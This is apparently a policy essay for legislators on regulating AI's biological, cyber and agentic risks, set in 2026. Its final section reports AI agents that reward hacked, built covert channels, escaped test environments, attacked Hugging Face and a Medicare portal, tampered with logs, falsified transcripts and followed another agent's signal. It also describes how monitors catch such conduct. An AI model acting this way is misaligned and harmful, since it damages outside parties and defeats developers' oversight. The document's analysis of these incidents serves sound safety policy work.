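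In November 2026 Anthropic published the results of an exercise in which teams, some of them experts, used Claude Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific projects (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often rated its ideas as more novel than they were. It seems to save experts a good deal of time, but not yet to supply the judgment needed to make a difficult project work.

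### What developers did about it

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had. In a trial Anthropic ran before the release, participants with Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well as those without it, compared with 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company had not shown that Opus 4 would help someone build a weapon, but could no longer rule it out.

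A month later, OpenAI announced that it expected its next models to reach the "high" risk level in its own framework, according to EA Crux Project's online reference work *Bioweapons*. In July 2025, OpenAI added the safeguards for that level to its ChatGPT agent. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year for the same reason.

The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations for dangerous content. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed risky queries to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Many of the blocked users were doing ordinary science. In August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% but still barred sensitive work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's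 *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Vetting users lets a company keep strong safeguards for the public without denying the model to vaccine researchers, although vetting favors scientists at established institutions.

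These safeguards matter more than they did in 2025, when they were a precaution in case models could help. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, puts the model at the company's CB-1 level, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

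Anthropic writes these definitions, chooses most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed them. It revised the threshold for new weapons in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In an outside review of version 5.1, MCNAIR found that the newest automated test it knew of for CB-2 dated from late May, three months before that version's release. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on version 5.2 but wants the company to say what result would have changed it. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether a model is close to a threshold or whether Anthropic will move the threshold when a model reaches it.

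### The skeptics' case

The history of biological attacks supports the skeptics. Attacks by individuals and small groups have been rare, and most have killed few people or none. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella, which sickened hundreds of people but killed nobody. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. Many scientists think existing precautions are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

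The usual reply is that attacks have been rare because few people had both the skill and the wish to carry one out, and AI could make the skill common. That is plausible, but rare intent alone would explain the record just as well, and AI does little to change intent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to become twice as likely. They evidently think the other barriers would hold to some extent, although doubling the risk of a pandemic would still be a very large harm.

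Skeptics also argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, answer that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. A novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

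That figure can support either side. If so many people already have the basic skills and almost none of them attack anyone, a shortage of skill is probably not what has kept attacks rare. The laboratory trial also counts against Jia and colleagues, since more than 90% of the participants still had not succeeded after eight weeks of practice.

Evidence of actual misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes the five biological cases. In one, a group linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible or more harmful. In another, a scientist spent weeks trying to adapt bird flu to spread between people.

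The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic banned the accounts but was unsure what the researchers intended. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases whether the work was linked to a weapons program. All of the pathogens were existing public health threats that there are good reasons to study, and scientists in blocked countries may have hidden their identities simply to use a better model. The cases show that people use AI for research that could contribute to a weapon, but they are not evidence that anyone was building one.

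Of the objections, harm to legitimate research should most influence how legislators write a rule. Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines, and Anthropic's August change suggests how many harmless requests a cautious filter can catch. A rule that only demanded more refusals would delay useful medicine, and the developer would have little reason to correct the problem.

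### Four places to regulate

A legislature can regulate general-purpose models, biological design tools and their data, the release of open weights, or the sale of synthetic DNA. Each option requires action from different people and leaves a different gap.

| Where | Who must act | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Developers | State laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework | AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks | AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers | Users can switch to a model with weaker safeguards |
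| Design tools and data | Universities, toolmakers, database managers | No general duty to assess tools | AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research | No dedicated law | Many tools are already public |
| Open-weight release | Developers, before they publish | No official can block a release | Commission can restrict a model on the EU market | No dedicated law | Copies outlast any recall |
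| Synthetic DNA | Suppliers and makers of DNA printers | Binding for federal grantees; wider bills pending | Commission has proposed binding rules | Voluntary guidance since 2024 | Private buyers and older machines |

American state laws let developers decide how strong to make the safeguards on their general-purpose models. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out after the September report that the EU requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks, but no US federal policy does.

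Even a strict rule on one company would leave large gaps. When Claude refused the request about chikungunya, the group's software automatically sent it to another AI model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. A minimum standard therefore has to cover every model capable enough to help, including those from companies that have promised little.

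Biological design tools are hard to regulate because academic groups build many of them on modest budgets and publish them for anyone to use. A law aimed at the largest models will usually not cover them. Licensing every tool would burden thousands of scientists to stop very few attackers. A narrower option is to control the most dangerous data, for example by letting only vetted researchers see new results on what makes a virus more transmissible. This works only for data that nobody has published yet.

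Developers can also make their tools' output easier to trace. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept that marks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, so that a DNA supplier could recognize them. An attacker could choose a tool that adds no mark, so the method is more useful for clearing legitimate orders than for catching dangerous ones.

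### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight release weakens every safeguard described so far. Classifiers and bans on suspicious users work only while the model runs on its developer's servers. Developers can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but others can retrain it to comply. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working.

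This problem is no longer distant. In the *Beam* comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, also scored 52% on the virology test, tying for third place among the 13 models. That score alone doesn't make it a serious danger, for the reasons the laboratory trial revealed. But once an open-weight model can give a novice real help, stricter safeguards on closed models will hinder only attackers who don't know they can use the open-weight model instead.

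Any rule on open-weight models has to apply before the weights are published. A regulator could require developers to test a model with its refusals trained away, because an attacker would use that version. It could also ask them to offer a new model only through their own servers for some months first, leaving time to find problems while they could still withdraw it. Both measures would delay releases that many people value, because open weights let outsiders study a model, adapt it and run it without sending private data to a company. American and European regulators also have little power over a developer in China that publishes its weights online. This is the strongest reason for a legislature to put some of its effort into barriers that work whichever model an attacker uses.

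### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA provides such a barrier. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers or make it with a benchtop machine. A supplier can check the sequence and the customer before filling an order, and the check works the same way whether the buyer got help from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

On November 5, 2026, the White House made DNA screening, which had been mostly voluntary, a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and report those that raise concern. New machines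 must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's largest gap is that companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that screen nobody, and such suppliers save the cost of screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, lists other weaknesses that American biosecurity experts identified. The policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must write the standards and test the screening systems, is not guaranteed enough money to do so. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that scientists can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, and argued for more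 spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

AI might also help attackers disguise a dangerous sequence. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs, already updated to resist this, against proteins that AI had redesigned. Two reliably detected even fragments of 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after further upgrades. These results are encouraging for now, but they depended on updates to the programs, so a statute should require regular testing and let an agency set and revise the technical standard.

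Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the private market. NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law that covers every supplier and requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. The extra burden should be fairly small, because suppliers with federally funded customers will need screening systems anyway. Major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation for the whole market. Hopkins (2026) adds in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which would extend the law's reach without a treaty.

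How much harm such a law would prevent depends heavily on the suppliers it misses. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization that also helped fund the laboratory trial. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would stop it. An attacker who knew which suppliers were in the other 28% could order from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find. A law that covered every supplier would rely much less on secrecy.

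## AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals and governments break into computers every day, while biological attacks are rare, so legislators have far better evidence that cyberattacks will cause harm. AI suits this work because it mostly involves reading code, trying different approaches and typing commands, and it needs no laboratory. Victims can usually repair the damage with time and money. The exceptions include stolen secrets, which can't be made secret again, and attacks that cut off a hospital or a water supply.

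This section covers attacks in which people choose a target and use AI to reach it. Attacks that AI models carry out on their own call for different rules. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes one such attack, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The UK's hardest test

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model can attack safely. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no exploitable path built in, so a model must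 find a mistake its builders missed.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

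In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a separate set based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

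Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate against this network is very probably above three in four. But every run used the same network with the same setup error, so the results are much weaker evidence of how it would do against other networks.

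The test's more serious flaw is that it had no security team. An intruder that works for 15 hours gives an alert team many chances to notice it, and the test could not measure how often a team would. Switching off the safeguards matters less, because a thief who stole the model would not face them either.

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model reached this level if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The institute's results support the rating, which is useful because OpenAI wrote the definition and applied it to its own models. Despite the rating, OpenAI said in September that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first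 limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Real attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. This is the most direct of the official accounts because it describes how the attackers used AI, but "a marked rise" does not specify how large the increase was.

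Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count does not show how many did. A single flaw in a popular product could also produce hundreds of reports at once.

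The FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers can target a system without breaking into it, so the warning does not establish that these campaigns succeeded. In October, the FBI and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had issued an advisory about Chinese government-linked attackers who combine automated and hands-on methods. Automated hacking tools are decades older than today's AI models, so a campaign that uses automation is not necessarily AI-assisted.

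Better statistics will be hard to get because victims see logins and network traffic, which look much the same whether a person or an AI produced them. A developer can read the attacker's requests if the model runs on its servers, but only the attacker can read them if the model is open-weight. We can be fairly confident that attacks rose in autumn 2026, but nobody has shown how much of the rise AI caused.

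### Is ordinary security enough?

The NCSC added that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Such practice includes installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. If the NCSC is right, a legislature might do more good by getting hospitals to install updates than by regulating AI models. I think this argument is largely right for the attacks seen so far.

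But many organizations don't follow good practice, and cheaper attacks let criminals reach more of them. Suppose a criminal group has $100,000 to spend and one organization in 20 has defenses weak enough to fail. If each attempt takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, the group can try 50 targets and will break into two or three. If each attempt costs $168, the median on Zero Energy, it can try 595 and will break into about 30, twelve times as many, even though neither the attacks nor the defenses have changed in quality. A real gang would gain somewhat less, since it still has to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, but small organizations that were never worth an expert's time become worth attacking.

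Good practice may also stop working. Zero Energy followed many recommended defenses, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it every time. This is consistent with the NCSC's account, because the NCSC was describing criminals with cheap or resold models, while the institute tested one of the strongest models in existence. But the result suggests that the advice will eventually become inadequate, especially for organizations with nobody on duty at night. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that intelligence agencies had warned company boards in June that "it is not enough to have controls" unless those controls also work during a real incident.

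### Weaknesses in encryption

Good security practice helps least if the encryption itself is weak. Encryption protects bank logins and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve fast enough to break it. If AI finds a faster way to solve one of these problems, every system that depends on that problem becomes less secure. An attacker can also copy encrypted messages today and read them once a method exists. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting such messages, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

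Anthropic openly published its first findings of this kind in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on a new signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. On November 30, the company published work on the mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the work offered no practical way to break the standards, but that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

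Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used online while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The findings, which caused alarm that month, are still secret, and the companies have restricted access to them and withheld their methods. Both companies also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which does not share these flaws, by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

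On December 2 the NSA and two other federal agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, which the agencies said "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." The agencies did not name the affected systems. The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

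Secrecy gives defenders time but makes it hard for them to know what to fix first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to infer the affected systems from the wording of official guidance, and warns that a panicked upgrade could knock important services offline. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

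The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to a December summary by Digg. In a joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had written in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at testing new encryption, because the world was already replacing what it had.

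### Comparing the rules

Any rule on AI's cyber abilities has to account for attackers and defenders needing the same skills. A model that finds a flaw in hospital software can help the manufacturer repair it or a criminal exploit it, and the two requests may look identical. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They said in the same letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, but both claims fit the test results. A ban on these abilities would mainly take them away from defenders, since criminals would ignore it.

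As with biological misuse, open-weight models limit what rules on closed models can achieve. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

| Rule | Who must act | Law today | Does it help against open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developers | Voluntary in the US | Only by giving defenders a head start |
| Customer checks | Developers and resellers | Mostly voluntary | No |
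| Security for model weights | Developers | EU requires protection; US state laws require a published plan | No |
| Disclosure duties | Developers and victims | EU and Japan require many breach reports | Yes |
| Upgrade requirements | Infrastructure operators and suppliers | US deadlines bind federal systems | Yes |

Under staged release, a developer gives defenders a new model before everyone else so they can find and fix software flaws first. OpenAI did a version of this with Astra. The head start helps only if people install the fixes. If an open-weight model catches up after six months and a water utility updates its software once a year, the utility may still be exposed. Developers also tend to choose large technology companies as early testers. This makes sense for widely used software, but a statute could reserve some places for the firms that supply hospitals and utilities.

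Customer checks let a developer give verified security researchers more help than anonymous users. They supplement refusals, which are getting better but still fail. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a persistent attacker draws attention, and OpenAI makes the model stricter for users it flags as high-risk. The attacker then needs a new account, which the resellers described by the NCSC provide. A rule on customer checks should therefore also cover resellers.

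Security standards for model weights aim to stop thieves from copying the model. A thief with a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would have the abilities the institute measured, and there would be no account to ban. California makes large developers explain how they protect their weights but sets no minimum standard, so a legislature could add one and have outsiders test whether developers meet it. The benefit is temporary, because a theft matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model. It is still worth having because defenders need the months before that happens.

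A duty to disclose could apply to victims or developers. Japan noticed its October surge within weeks because victims reported breaches, and developers could add what they learn from the accounts they ban. The AI companies disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses voluntarily. California's list of reportable incidents does not seem to cover a dangerous discovery that has hurt nobody, so a less careful developer could have stayed silent or published everything.

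A statute also has to specify who receives such a report. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it might prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it. Soghoian argues that the existing federal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics behind the codes. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in those decisions. Congress could require developers to report to a civilian agency as well, and set a deadline for deciding whom to warn.

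Upgrade requirements, like DNA screening, work regardless of which model the attacker uses. Otto reported that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from January 1, 2027, and that a 2026 executive order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, have endorsed a faster transition. Neither deadline applies to private hospitals or town water companies. These operators often have the least money and the fewest staff, so if they were required to upgrade without funding, they would probably miss deadlines or botch the upgrades.

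A legislature could start by extending the purchasing rule to critical infrastructure. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An operator that buys equipment it can secure later avoids paying to replace it early. The legislature could then set deadlines for existing systems, with the earliest for those whose failure would endanger lives.

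## AI agents that act outside their instructions

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, while doing research tasks or taking tests for the company that built them. This differs from a commissioned cyberattack, in which the person who commissions it chooses the victim.

An agent is a model connected to software that gives it a goal, runs whatever command it writes and returns the result so it can write the next one. This cycle sometimes continues for days. An agent can delete a file, send an email or submit a form before anyone has checked its work, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until a person acts on it.

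Agents often act outside their instructions when they can't finish a task. If developers score only the result, training can reinforce cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The harm an agent can do depends on what it can access, which may be a single document or, if it has a browser and passwords, other people's systems. Agents that share what they find can get further than any of them could alone, because each can build on the others' shortcuts.

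Some people object to calling these agents "rogue." Fortune (2026) quoted one critic who said that the agents in an Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." The critic is partly right. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it would take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Legislators don't need to divide the blame between the setup and the model, because the developer is responsible for both.

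### Three cases from 2026

On June 19, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and had not given it the safeguards its public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal and created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

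OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. The company told the Australian government on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for public tips. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long," according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

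The July attack on Hugging Face was much larger, and there were warning signs before it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in May, agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate and offline. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected system without understanding what the messages meant, then resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt their message board.

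The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating but reasoned that the scorer would reject it. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

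The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face announced the breach of its servers on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI investigated only after one of its own security alerts on July 19. It disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

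METR's figures are the best available but approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information.

The third case did little damage. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. Anthropic notified the department 81 days later, on October 7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so a rule that covered only the most powerful models could miss a case like this.

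Tests by outsiders can go wrong too. Fortune reported that during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and erased the evidence. A rule on containing agents should therefore cover anyone who runs a powerful model without its safeguards, including a government.

### How often agents misbehave

Incident reports show what can happen but not how often. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, about one in 120 million. At that rate, a billion runs would still produce about eight. The figure may be too low, because a search can miss incidents, and it is weak evidence about agents with more freedom or harder tasks.

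The rate was much higher on ExploitGym in July. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. That is 6% if the total was 20,000, and less if it was higher. More than half of the 1,200 then joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. These figures come from a single test with reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks, so agents doing ordinary work probably misbehave less often.

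Misbehavior can also increase during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that complex cheating became more common as the run went on. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings, probed the limits of their tools and sent each other unauthorized messages. OpenAI found these trends with monitoring it had improved after the attack, so a developer with weaker monitoring might miss them.

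The instructions and software around an agent also affect its behavior. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI designed the test with the attack in mind, so the improvement may be smaller in new situations, but the result is still a strong argument against switching off every safeguard for internal work.

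Agents working in groups can also adopt one another's goals, which OpenAI lists among the causes of the July attack. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

In one exchange OpenAI published, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Other agents refused to take part. These examples come from one incident, so they don't show how often agents influence each other. But a developer that tests agents only one at a time will miss this kind of influence.

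### What a rule could require

A legislature could require developers to report incidents, limit what agents can access, label them, prepare to shut them down, or pay for the harm they cause.

Incident reporting needs a clear trigger. The triggers in the state laws are narrow, and the Medicare breach would probably not have met them. The Hugging Face attack might have, because the agents tampered with some records of their own actions, which could count as deceiving the developer. According to The Next Web, European rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. A better trigger would be any unauthorized access to an outside system or any escape from a closed test environment, whether or not it caused harm. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, few enough for a small government office to handle.

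When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. Most deadlines run from discovery, and OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, so a 72-hour rule would have changed nothing at that stage. But if the escape that OpenAI's team saw in late May had counted as an incident, a report would have been due around the start of June, more than five weeks before the attack. To write it, the company might also have had to work out what its agents were doing.

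Developers can act earlier by limiting an agent's access. They can restrict it to approved sites, give it read-only access, and require a person to approve risky steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI had similar monitoring for much of its other work but not for the July tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

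Agents that make purchases should have a spending limit they can't change. If a user authorizes $200 for a train ticket, the card company can decline anything above that. None of the three cases involved a purchase, so the evidence for a spending rule is weaker, but a cap is easy to set up and its failure would be easy to see.

An identification rule would require an agent to tell each website that it is automated and who operates it. The site could then refuse the agent, limit it to reading, or contact its operator when something went wrong. An agent that works around restrictions might also drop its label, so the developer's network should add the label to all outgoing traffic. Even that would fail if agents found an unmonitored route or attacked through someone else's computer, as some did in July. Criminals would not label their agents, so identification is most useful for ordinary mistakes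 by legitimate companies, such as the Philadelphia tip.

A shutdown plan specifies who can stop an agent, how fast, and who can approve restarting it. Since July, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A statute could require such a plan and regular drills. But a plan only helps once someone notices a problem, and an agent can take many actions in 30 minutes.

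Liability gives developers a financial reason to do all this without an official choosing the method. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer was careless, while strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care. The case for strict liability is fairly strong when a developer tests a model without safeguards, because the victim never agreed to the test and could have done little to prevent the harm. It is weaker when a customer gives an agent broad access and a vague instruction, because the customer may have been better able to avoid the harm.

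### The Medicare breach under each rule

The Australian documents contain enough dates to test these rules against a real case.

| Rule | When it could have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits with a live monitor | June 19 | Could have blocked the break-in |
| Agent identification | June 19 | Portal could have refused the agent or traced it to OpenAI |
| Shutdown plan | June 19, if someone had noticed | Probably none |
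| Report within 72 hours of discovery | By August 15 | Notice at least 26 days earlier |
| Report within 15 days of discovery | By August 27 | Notice at least 14 days earlier |
| Liability | Before June 19, as an incentive | Uncertain, because the damage was small |

The reporting dates assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12. If it discovered the breach earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier too.

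Only access limits had a good chance of preventing the breach. Identification would have helped if the operators had set up the portal to treat agents differently, but few sites have had a reason to do that. The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, when nobody was watching it, so even with a plan for human intervention, people would almost certainly have acted too late.

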